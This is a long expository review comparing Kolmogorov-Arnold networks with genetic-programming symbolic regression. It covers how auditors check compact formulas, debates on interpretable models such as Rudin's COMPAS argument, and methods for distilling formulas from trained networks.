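Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez copied the PySR figures from Matsubara and colleagues instead of running PySR themselves. In Martinek's later test, which used different scoring and capped formula length, PySR's engine scored 44.7% and Martinek's own genetic program, TiSR, scored 69.4% on the same formulas. KAN-SR's lead on the ordinary data may therefore come largely from how each study ran and scored its searches. Its lead on the data with irrelevant columns, 44.2% against 6.7%, is more impressive. A KAN can flatten the curve for an input that doesn't matter, while a genetic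 program may keep picking that input by chance.

It is unclear how much of the success is due to KANs. The friction law is one of the products the program tries before it trains any network, and AI Feynman's simplifications can solve physics formulas without KANs. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez didn't test the program with the KANs removed. They also tuned the complexity scores during their experiments, so the scores could be fitted to this benchmark.

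The KAN-SR paper acknowledges that its method often fails to produce any formula that fits well when the true formula lies outside what a single layer and the simplifications can express. It says genetic programs do better in these cases because they search a wider space. The KAN-based program is therefore more brittle in this respect.

A second experiment simulated 12 batches of fermentation, with 2% noise. The true growth rate of the microbes is proportional to

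X·S / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))

where X is the amount of microbes and S is the amount of sugar. KAN-SR recovered the dependence on S but missed the factor with X. In these simulations X stays below about 7, so the missing factor varies by only about 5%, which is hard to see in noisy data. The formulas still predicted the concentrations closely, but they would overestimate growth in a much denser culture.

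### Four particle masses

Genetic programming and a KAN met directly in a study of particle physics. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried to rediscover a law from the 1960s that relates the masses of certain particles to two whole or half numbers, the isospin I and the hypercharge Y:

M = aY + b[I(I + 1) − ¼Y²] + c

For a family of particles that includes the proton and neutron, the KAN trained by He and colleagues predicted masses with an RMSE of 1.10 MeV. Plain PySR reached 3.18 MeV, and PySR with the extra inputs I², Y² and I(I + 1) reached 0.75 MeV. They conclude that the KAN offers the best balance of accuracy, simplicity and physical meaning.

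The family has four groups of particles, so the dataset has only four masses to fit. He and colleagues copied each one 1,000 times to stabilize the KAN's training, which they acknowledge adds no information.

| Particles | I | Y | Measured mass | KAN | Plain PySR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleons | ½ | 1 | 939 | 939.6 | 942.0 |
| Lambda | 0 | 0 | 1116 | 1115.5 | 1111.5 |
| Sigma | 1 | 0 | 1193 | 1193.8 | 1191.5 |
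| Xi | ½ | −1 | 1318 | 1316.1 | 1321.0 |

The formula from the KAN is

M = −188.26Y + 39.14·I(I + 1) − 17.03Y² + 1115.50

The KAN's formula has four coefficients for four masses, so a formula of this form can fit the data exactly, as it does with the coefficients −189.5, 38.5, −16.375 and 1116. The KAN's error of 1.10 probably comes from rounding, because its training error had fallen almost to zero. PySR's formula with extra inputs also has four coefficients, so the difference between 0.75 and 1.10 doesn't show which formula is better.

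Plain PySR returned a formula with three coefficients:

M = 80I² − 189.5Y + 1111.5

PySR's formula reproduces the law for these particles, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. In all four groups ¼Y² equals I − I², so the bracket in the law, I(I + 1) − ¼Y², equals 2I². PySR's formula is therefore the law with a = −189.5, b = 40 and c = 1111.5. He and colleagues got the same constants, and the same RMSE of 3.18, when they fitted the law by least squares.

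The KAN's formula differs from the law in its coefficient of Y², which should be minus a quarter of the coefficient of I(I + 1), or −9.8, but is −17.0. The law has three constants for four masses, so it makes one testable prediction. The average of the nucleon and xi masses should equal a weighted average of the lambda and sigma masses, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The measured values are close but not equal, at 1128.5 and 1135.25. The KAN uses a fourth independent coefficient to fit this discrepancy, which lowers the error but removes the prediction.

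The KAN also received more help than PySR. He and colleagues applied a "Physics Filter" to keep the KAN's formula from becoming too complex, then rearranged the result by hand towards the known law, using the relation between Y² and I that they had found with another KAN. They did not apply this relation to PySR's formula, though doing so would have shown that the formula was the law. By the study's own numbers, plain PySR recovered the law and the KAN did not, although they present the study as a win for the KAN.

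### KANs and genetic programs on the same problems

Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, ran KAN 2.0 and three search programs on the same problems, with the same data splits and rule for choosing a formula. They were testing their own method, so they had little stake in whether the KAN or PySR came out ahead. The table gives the median error over eight problems, scaled to make problems with different units comparable, and the median formula length for clean data.

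| Method | Error, clean data | Error, noisy data | Operations | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet | 0.0000079 | 0.0040 | 30 | 130 |
| Brush | 0.000039 | 0.0065 | 20 | 17 |
| Operon | 0.000097 | 0.0055 | 13 | 16 |
| PySR | 0.0024 | 0.0091 | 20 | 13 |
| KAN 2.0, before naming the curves | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | – | – |
| KAN 2.0, final formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 | 34 |

On clean data, replacing the KAN's learned curves with named functions (symbolification) tripled its error. The final formula had about six times PySR's error and 150 times Operon's, and it was longer than both of theirs. On noisy data, the KAN was slightly more accurate than PySR before it was converted to a formula, but the conversion doubled its error. This fits the other evidence that symbolification is the weak step.

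This comparison covers only eight problems, however, and the results of Sovrano and colleagues show how much a KAN's accuracy depends on its settings. The table also measures how accurately each method predicts, not whether it recovers the formula. Operon, for example, was far more accurate than PySR here but recovered no formulas on ERBench.

MorphingNet itself is another way to avoid choosing names early. Some of its units compute a function whose form changes smoothly with its parameters. A simple case is

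(exp(qz) − 1)/q,  where q = α + iω and i is the square root of −1

This is an exponential in z when ω = 0, a sine and a cosine when α = 0, and an oscillation that grows or dies away when both are nonzero. Gradient descent can therefore turn an exponential into a wave, which it cannot do in an expression tree. After training, a rewriting step replaces parts of the long formula with short named functions, keeping a replacement only if the error stays within a fixed limit.

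Gao and colleagues applied the rewriting to 138 formulas from runs on 48 synthetic datasets. In 104 cases the library contained every function in the true formula, and the rewriting recovered 96 of them (92%). Five of the eight failures kept a hyperbolic tangent where the true formula had an exponential, with errors of 0.00002 or less. This is the same kind of mistake as the bell curve and the sine. The recovery rate is high, but the test was favorable. The method recovered all 36 formulas in a group with the form (a + bu)/(1 + cv²), which closely resembles another of MorphingNet's units, a polynomial divided by 1 plus the square of a polynomial.

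In the other 34 cases the true formula contained J₀ and another function missing from the library. MorphingNet recovered none of them, but its errors stayed below one in a million, compared with about one in ten thousand for Operon. This supports the last part of Liu and colleagues' argument, that a gradient-trained network can still be useful when the library lacks the true function. The support for KANs is only indirect, because MorphingNet isn't one. An Operon user who suspected a Bessel function could also have added it to the library.

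### Missing comparisons

None of the studies here gives the recovery rate of an ordinary KAN, with the standard way of naming curves, on a benchmark where a genetic program ran under the same rules. ERBench and the 2025 edition of SRBench did not include a KAN. KAN-SR's rates on SRSD come from a different study than its rivals' rates. Among the studies that run a KAN and a genetic program on the same data, the one on particle masses has only four data points, and the one by Gao and colleagues reports the KAN's error but not its recovery rate.

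KANs also did better in tests run by researchers with a stake in them. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, Faroughi and colleagues, and He and colleagues all proposed or promoted a KAN-based method, and it came out ahead in their comparisons. Gao and colleagues used KAN 2.0 only as a baseline, and its formulas were less accurate than those of all three search programs. Running a KAN on ERBench's secret formulas would give a recovery rate to compare with PySR's.

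## What can an auditor check in a compact formula?

Benchmarks test programs on known formulas. A new dataset usually has no known formula, so an auditor has to compare the result with everything else people know about the subject. If the formula is short, the auditor can make many of these comparisons by hand.

### Seven checks on a stopping distance

Suppose that a program has fitted braking tests and returned this formula for a car's stopping distance in meters:

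d = vt + 0.047v²/(μ − 0.05)

Here v is the car's speed in meters per second, t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tires and the road, which has no units and ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 in the tests. The formula is invented, but over that range it stays within about 5% of the textbook formula, vt + v²/(2gμ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². An auditor can make seven checks without knowing the textbook formula.

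1. Variables: the formula uses speed, reaction time and friction. It leaves out the slope of the road, so it will be wrong on a steep hill.
2. Signs: the distance rises with speed and reaction time and falls as friction increases, as it should.
3. Units: vt is in meters. Since v² is in m²/s², the constant 0.047 must be in s²/m, the inverse of an acceleration. A physicist might guess that it stands for 1/(2g), which is 0.051.
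4. Limits: a car at rest has a stopping distance of zero. With enormous friction the distance shrinks to vt, which the car covers before the driver brakes.
5. Division by zero: the denominator is zero at μ = 0.05, roughly the friction of wet ice. Just below that value the formula gives a negative distance.
6. Guaranteed bounds: for any range of inputs, the auditor can calculate limits that the output cannot exceed.
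7. Recomputation: for v = 20, t = 1.5 and μ = 0.7, the formula gives 30 + 18.8/0.65 = 58.9 meters. Anyone can compare this with the output of the software that uses the formula.

The fault at μ = 0.05 is the most serious finding, and a good score on the test data would not reveal it, because nobody tested the car on ice.

The sixth check uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with a range and works out the range of every intermediate result. For speeds from 10 to 30, reaction times from 1 to 2 and friction from 0.4 to 0.9, vt lies between 10 and 60, 0.047v² between 4.7 and 42.3, and μ − 0.05 between 0.35 and 0.85. The fraction lies between 4.7/0.85 = 5.5 and 42.3/0.35 = 120.9, so the distance lies between 15.5 and 180.9 meters. These bounds hold for every combination of inputs in those ranges, including untested ones. The same method can guarantee the sign of a quantity. The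 rate at which d changes with speed is t + 0.094v/(μ − 0.05), which lies between 2.1 and 10.1, so the distance rises with speed throughout these ranges.

The bounds always contain the formula's true range, but they can be too wide because interval arithmetic treats repeated variables as if they were independent. For x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, it gives a range from 0 to 1, although the product never exceeds 0.25. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* builds these checks into genetic programming by calculating each candidate's derivatives and using interval arithmetic to test whether the candidate respects the bounds and signs the user specified. The paper reports that the interval bounds are often very wide, so the search may reject good formulas.

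The check on variables shows which inputs a formula uses, but those may not be the ones that matter. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, in *SRBench++*, gave several programs a dataset with 20 inputs, ten of them irrelevant. PySR's formula had the best overall score for accuracy, simplicity and choice of inputs:

7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

The formula includes only three of the ten relevant inputs, along with two irrelevant ones, x₂ and x₆. A reader can see that the formula depends on x₂ but needs other information to learn that x₂ is noise.

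### What plots of edge functions allow

Some of the seven checks also work on a KAN's curves before symbolification.

| Check | On plots of a KAN's edge functions |
|---|---|
| Variables | Yes: an input whose curves are all flat has no effect |
| Signs | Only if every path from the input to the output has the same direction |
| Units | No: a learned curve has no named constants to interpret |
| Limits | Only inside the range of the grid |
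| Division by zero | No: a spline is always finite, so a very steep curve is the only hint |
| Guaranteed bounds | Yes, with a computer |
| Recomputation | Roughly, by reading values off the plots |

The sign check fails even for the network that computes xy from x + y and x² + y². Raising x raises both sums, but one adds to the output and the other subtracts from it, so the net effect depends on y, which no single plot shows. An auditor can bound the output of any network, since each curve has a highest and a lowest value on a given range, but the bounds usually become looser with every layer.

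The plots work best for finding which variables matter. In the knot experiment, Liu and colleagues saw that the network relied mainly on three of its 17 inputs. To test this, they trained another KAN on those three alone. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.6% for the original, so the other 14 inputs added only a little.

An auditor can also read a whole relation from plots. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to tell real knots from fake ones made by shuffling the data. In some of these networks only three curves mattered, all shaped like logarithms, which implied that −log V + log μᵣ + log λ = 0, or V = μᵣλ. Here V is a volume associated with the knot, and μᵣ and λ are two lengths. The relation is true by definition, so it was not a discovery, but the example shows that people can read a correct formula from the plots when the network is small enough.

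### Auditing the mobility-edge formula

The KAN's formula for the boundary between spread-out and localized electron states is a good subject for an audit because theory gives the right answer, αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The network's version was

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Dividing an equation of this kind by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so the auditor can divide by 22.565 to give λ the same coefficient as in the theory.

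| Term | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 2 | 2 |
| αE | 1 | 0.93 |
| constant | −2 | −2.41 |
| α² | 0 | 0.16 |
| E² | 0 | 0.07 |
| α | 0 | 0.04 |
| E | 0 | 0.03 |

The network found the right variables and correctly left out the phase of the material's repeating potential, which was also an input. In its formula, the coefficient of αE is 7% too small, the constant is 21% too large, and four terms should not be there.

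An auditor who didn't know the theory could still find most of these errors. One check uses symmetry. Changing α to −α reverses the sign of every energy but doesn't change which states are localized, so the boundary must stay the same when α and E both change sign. The terms in αE, α² and E² pass this test. The auditor can cross out the terms in α and E, which fail it.

Another check uses a limit. At α = 0 the material reduces to an older and well-understood model, in which the boundary is at λ = 1 for every energy. The network's formula gives

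λ = 1.21 − 0.015E − 0.034E²

which ranges from 1.04 to 1.21 for energies between −2 and 2. The limit shows that the constant is wrong and that the E² term should go. Neither check can remove the α² term or correct the 0.93, and for those the auditor would need to fit the simplified formula to the data again.

The formula still classified 99.0% of the states correctly because its errors partly cancel, so accuracy alone would not have revealed them. With α = 0.5 and E = 2, the boundary is at λ = 0.50 in the theory and at 0.55 in the network. At E = 0 the values are 1.00 and 1.18. Given the high accuracy, few of the tested states can have been in that gap.

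Liu and colleagues also tried a harder model, whose true boundary is E + exp(p) − λ cosh p = 0, where p controls how quickly the links between distant sites weaken. Automatic symbolification gave a formula with sines inside sines, arctangents, a hyperbolic tangent and the exponential of a square, and it was right for 97.1% of the states. Assuming a hyperbolic cosine shortened the formula and slightly lowered its accuracy, and allowing only straight lines and parabolas cut the accuracy to 95.4%. The exact law was right for 98.6%, which is 1.5 points more than the automatic formula, though the two look nothing alike.

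### Six formulas for a knot

An explicit formula can also be too long to audit. In the knot experiment, the goal was to predict the signature from the length λ and from the real and imaginary parts, μᵣ and μᵢ, of a second quantity. Mathematicians working with DeepMind's network had already found a formula:

λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

Liu and colleagues compared it with five formulas from KANs.

| Formula | Variables | Fitted constants | Test accuracy |
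|---|---|---|---|
| A (human) | 3 | 0 | 83.1% |
| B | 3 | 10 | 62.6% |
| C | 3 | 11 | 71.9% |
| D | 3 | 22 | 84.0% |
| E | 3 | 4 | 82.8% |
| F | 2 | 8 | 77.8% |

Only D was more accurate than the human formula, by 0.9 points. It contains a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube and several exponentials, some nested. An auditor could in principle apply all seven checks to it, but would need a computer to find even the sign of the effect of λ. In formula A, the effect of λ has the same sign as μᵣ. The outputs of A and D are almost perfectly correlated across the dataset (r² = 0.997), so D is largely a more complicated version of A.

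Formula E came from a KAN after Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials:

4.76λμᵣ / (6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ² + 3.09μᵢ)

This is recognizably the human formula with a spurious term in μᵢ. The denominator of A is zero only when μᵣ and μᵢ are both zero, but an auditor can see that the extra term makes the denominator of E zero at μᵣ = 0 and μᵢ ≈ −0.87 as well. The auditor would have to check whether any knot has values near these.

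Another advantage of the human formula is that mathematicians could use it in a proof. They derived a limit on how far twice the signature can be from the value of formula A. Such a proof covers knots outside the dataset and would be very hard to obtain for formula D.

### Should models be interpretable from the start?

Some researchers want high-stakes decisions to rely only on models that allow such checks. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against training a black box and then explaining it with a second model. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

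Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race was one of the factors, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can produce scores close to those of a model that doesn't.

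COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms for a formula with three inputs. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would notice the omission at once in a short formula. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

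Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful measurements. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

Critics have questioned this claim about accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which combinations of many models were slightly more accurate than single decision trees and rule lists.

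Rudin and her colleagues repeated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if one counts the whole process of cleaning and reworking the data. Comparisons on fixed datasets leave that process out, so they can't settle the question. The drug-research study does suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small when a suitable interpretable model exists.

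Other critics doubt that a model is easier to understand just because it belongs to an interpretable type. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes a study in two areas of public policy, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) similarly argue that symbolic regression researchers confuse short equations with interpretable ones, and that scientists need to understand the mechanism behind an equation. For example, the tanh formula that a program found for Kepler's law is short and accurate but has nothing to do with gravity. They also doubt that a discovery can be both new and interpretable when scientists lack the prior knowledge to explain it.

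The objection seems right about science, but an auditor often has a more modest aim. They can check a formula's bounds and look for division by zero and missing variables even when nobody can explain it. These checks would have revealed the danger on icy roads even if the auditor knew nothing about friction.

### A formula for resistant hypertension

In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find patients whose high blood pressure seems to resist treatment, because up to a fifth of these patients have a treatable hormone disorder that doctors often miss. Their program, FEAT, uses genetic programming to build a few features from health records and combines them by logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features to give the logarithm of the odds. They trained it on 899 patients whose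 charts experts had reviewed. The final formula has six terms and a constant.

| Feature | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood pressure drugs | 1.33 | × 3.8 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | 0.95 | × 2.6 |
| Typically 1.25 or more visits a year while on four or more drugs | 0.49 | × 1.6 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | 0.42 | × 1.5 |
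| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 | × 1.5 |
| Variation in the yearly number of visits while on two drugs | −0.52 | × 0.6 per unit |

The calcium term surprised La Cava and colleagues, so they investigated it. Patients with resistant hypertension had high calcium more often, as did patients who had taken certain blood pressure drugs for longer. An overactive parathyroid gland can also raise both calcium and blood pressure. The researchers concluded that the term was clinically sensible. With a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, they would have had to find the calcium effect among 119,760 components.

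A reader can also find weaknesses in the formula. It multiplies a patient's odds by 2.6 when average pressure rises from 128.5 to 128.7, a change that means nothing medically. La Cava and colleagues suggest rounder thresholds, such as 130, which would be easier to remember but would not remove the jump. The formula has no term for heart failure or kidney disease, and it wrongly flagged some patients with those conditions. A larger model avoided some of these errors by using related measurements.

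On 300 new patients, the formula's area under the precision-recall curve, a score whose maximum is 1, was 0.78, and the random forest's was 0.90. That gap is substantial, although La Cava and colleagues call the loss small, citing the 0.69 and 0.75 from their earlier cross-validation. For two easier conditions, the formula and the forest were about equally accurate. How much accuracy a short formula loses therefore depends on the problem, and here the loss may be acceptable, since the formula only suggests whom to screen. At the chosen threshold, about 70% of the patients it flagged had resistant hypertension, and it found 62% of all patients with the condition.

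The formula is not ready for clinics, and La Cava and colleagues say it needs more refinement and validation. They also judged its clarity themselves instead of testing whether other doctors understood it.

### How well do people read formulas?

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured what makes a formula hard to read. They collected 334 responses to an online quiz about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for an output. For example, people had to estimate (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is about −41. Others asked about behavior, such as whether a formula was bounded over some range. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted the result, as a percentage:

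score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct compositions

A direct composition is one non-arithmetic operation applied to the result of another, such as the sine of a cosine. The running example, exp(sin(πx) + y × y), has nine nodes and scores 68 by this rule. The formula sin(cos(√x)) has only four nodes but scores lower, at about 58. This matters for formulas from KANs because every extra layer puts named functions inside other named functions.

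The rule explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and most of the people who took the quiz probably came from universities. The quiz also tested how well people handle abstract formulas, not whether they can relate one to a subject they know. Even so, the rule is better evidence than a count of nodes, because it is based on whether people answered correctly.

In *SRBench++*, an infectious disease specialist instead rated her trust, from 1 to 5, in formulas that predicted COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. De Franca and colleagues combined her ratings with accuracy and simplicity, and uDSR ranked first. One of its formulas, for deaths, was almost linear, with a single interaction between two variables.

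This is weak evidence about readability because there was only one expert, and her screen showed the program's name, the accuracy, the simplicity score and plots of the predictions alongside each formula. Her trust may have come from any of these, and accuracy and simplicity then counted again in the final score. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that comparing many formulas is difficult even for an expert.

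A reader can also recognize a formula that an automatic check rejects, as with Operon's leaf weights. In another *SRBench++* test, Operon returned 0.19 and 0.21 where the true formula has 0.2. Rounding both to 0.2 simplifies the denominator to the correct one.

Language models could help people who find formulas hard to read. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, had one model describe a formula in words and another rebuild the formula from the description alone. They accepted the description if the two formulas gave nearly the same outputs at 200 points, and otherwise asked for more detail. The method succeeded in 84% of 250 runs with a small language model from 2024.

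The method tests only whether the description matches the formula. On one synthetic dataset the true relation was

√(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²)

but PySR returned x₁x₂, which had an R² of 0.997. Every description of x₁x₂ passed, although the formula leaves out two of the four variables. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested whether the descriptions help anyone.

The strongest evidence about readers comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model also appeared to use either two or eight features of each apartment. The predictions were the same for everyone.

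People who saw a clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own estimates. They were also worse at noticing mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who couldn't.

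Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual, the gap essentially disappeared. There was also no gap in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model.

The participants were members of the public who used a model to make one estimate after another. Unlike auditors, they didn't have the time or a reason to look for the model's weak points. The researchers, who had both, used the coefficient for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would overprice, and built their test cases from that. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

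## Can a formula stand in for a trained network?

An auditor often has to deal with a network that is already in use. Fitting a formula to the network's outputs gives the auditor something to check. Unlike a formula fitted to measurements, this formula should match the network rather than the world, even where the network is wrong. If the network overprices small apartments, the formula should too.

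### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the formula reproduces the network's outputs. A common measure is R² with the network in place of the data:

fidelity = 1 − (average of (network − formula)²) / (variance of the network's outputs)

Suppose that a small network has learned from four measurements of y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and computes

max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

A search on the network's outputs at those four points could return x², which matches them exactly.

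| x | Network | Formula, x² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 |

The formula's fidelity to the network is 0.995 for x between 0 and 3 but −1.5 for x between 0 and 10, which is worse than a constant would score. The formula is the true law, so a scientist would be happy with it, but its prediction of the network's output at x = 10 is off by 56.

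Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on tests that required systematic generalization. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

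High fidelity also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, with an R² of 0.87. A linear formula fitted to the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.67 on the actual costs, while a linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 is suspiciously large, and some of it probably comes from how the formulas were fitted or tested. If both were least-squares fits to the same data, a linear correction could raise the network's R² to about 0.98.

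A second test in the same study is more convincing. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income. A linear formula's RMSE was 0.199 higher than the network's in those areas but 0.086 lower in the richest 10%. The formula's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so this reversal could not be detected from fidelity alone.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a much stricter standard, under which the simple model must give the same output as the complex one for every input in the domain. The sum of three max terms above meets that standard for the toy network. A formula that meets it for a large network may be as hard to read as the network itself.

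### How AI Feynman uses a network

A trained network can also help in searching for a formula that describes the data rather than the network. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) trained a network on the data and used it to break the problem into smaller ones. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation with nine inputs: the constant G, two masses and six coordinates.

1. **Units.** The program combines the inputs into ratios without units, such as m₂/m₁, which leaves six inputs.
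2. **Quick attempts.** It tries polynomials up to degree four and then short formulas in order of length. If one fits, the search ends.
3. **Training.** Otherwise it trains a network on the data. The next two steps need values of the function at chosen points, and the dataset rarely contains those points.
4. **Symmetry.** It shifts two inputs by the same amount, a test that KAN-SR later borrowed. Their difference replaces them if the network's output changes by less than seven times its error on validation data. In the example, this removes two inputs, one for the y coordinates and one for the z coordinates. The program also tests sums, products and ratios.
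5. **Separability.** It checks whether the function is a product of parts that share no variables, by comparing f(x₁, x₂) with f(x₁, c₂)·f(c₁, x₂)/f(c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the average inputs. For a product, such as x₁²(x₂ + 1), the two are always equal. For the sum x₁ + x₂ with averages of 2 and 3, the second expression gives 9.8 at (4, 5), where the sum is 9. A similar test detects sums.
6. **Recursion.** It starts again on each part. In the example, the mass ratio separates from the positions, and both parts then yield to polynomial fits, the second after the program inverts it.

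The user can test the final formula on the original measurements and discard the network, so it hardly matters here how closely the formula matches the network. The network only has to be accurate enough for the program's tests to give the right results, and Udrescu and Tegmark gave it 100,000 data points per formula. Their program found all 100 of their Feynman equations and 90% of a harder set, while Eureqa found 71 of the 100 and 15% of the harder set. Rates were much lower on noisy or realistic data in later benchmarks, which suggests that the method depends heavily on good data.

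Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, extended the idea to any part of a formula that can be computed separately, which they detect from the network's gradients. If x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through some h(x₁, x₂), the ratio of the output's slopes in x₁ and x₂ doesn't depend on any other input. They report that the new version typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise. People still have to prepare the data, and *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) describes the choice of coordinate system as a continuing limitation.

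### Force laws from a graph network

Symbolic distillation, which fits formulas to the parts of a trained network, largely goes back to Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They trained graph networks to predict how particles accelerate. In such a network, a message function takes two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian physics has the same structure, with forces as the messages.

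Each message in the standard network had 100 components, and none of them looked like a force. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty on the components, like the one in KAN training. In theory, if a message has only as many components as the space has dimensions, each should be a weighted sum of the true force's components. For springs and for forces that fall as 1/r or 1/r², fitting the message components as such sums gave an R² of at least 0.977, compared with at most 0.036 without the penalty. The penalty failed for electric charges, where R² was 0.004 or less. A network restricted to two or three message components from the start reached 0.947 and 0.980 on the charges, but the user has to know the right number of components.

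The researchers then ran Eureqa's genetic search on the strongest message component. For a 1/r² force in three dimensions it returned

(0.021·Δx·m₂ − 0.077·Δy·m₂)/r³

which is a weighted sum of force components, as expected. Not every search succeeded. The main benefit is a smaller search. If the message function and the second part each have a billion candidate formulas, a search for both together faces 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches face two billion.

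Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. From a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they trained a network to predict how dense the surroundings of each halo are. The penalty left one informative message component, and the search gave

density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M),  where e adds up (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇) over the neighbors

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbor's mass and r is the distance between them. After the researchers refitted the constants to the simulation data, the average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

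They then repeated the process without the densest 20% of halos. The network had a lower error than the formula on the halos used for training (0.063 against 0.081), but the formula had a lower error on the excluded halos (0.089 against 0.142). A formula with perfect fidelity would have reproduced the network's 0.142, so the formula did better because it departed from the network. This is one split of one simulation, but it illustrates why someone might want a formula even when the network is available.

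Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, packaged the procedure as software that uses PySR. Their version prunes the messages during training, so the user doesn't need to know the number of dimensions, and it recovered all four force laws they tried. They also trained networks on only ten data points, with a penalty for breaking a known physical equation. PySR recovered the solution of the heat equation from one of these networks, with a constant of 0.201 instead of the true 0.200. The network helped by supplying more points for the search.

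A network without such built-in structure can predict well and still yield nonsensical formulas. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and ran PySR on its force predictions for five samples of solar systems. PySR returned a different law each time, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain distance. The same search on a model that had access to the true masses and positions found Newton's law every time.

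Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used different rules for different samples. That seems likely, but the five formulas are weak evidence of what those rules are, because PySR always returns a formula, even when no short one describes the predictions.

### Programs from small networks

Some networks compute in steps, and a program with a loop describes them better than a formula does. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a four-step method that converts recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, as memory between one item of a sequence and the next.

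1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights, mostly through changes that leave the network's behavior the same, and rounds any that are very close to whole numbers.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and looks for a way to label them with bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a set of lookup tables.
4. It uses symbolic regression to find the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables, and inserts them into a Python loop.

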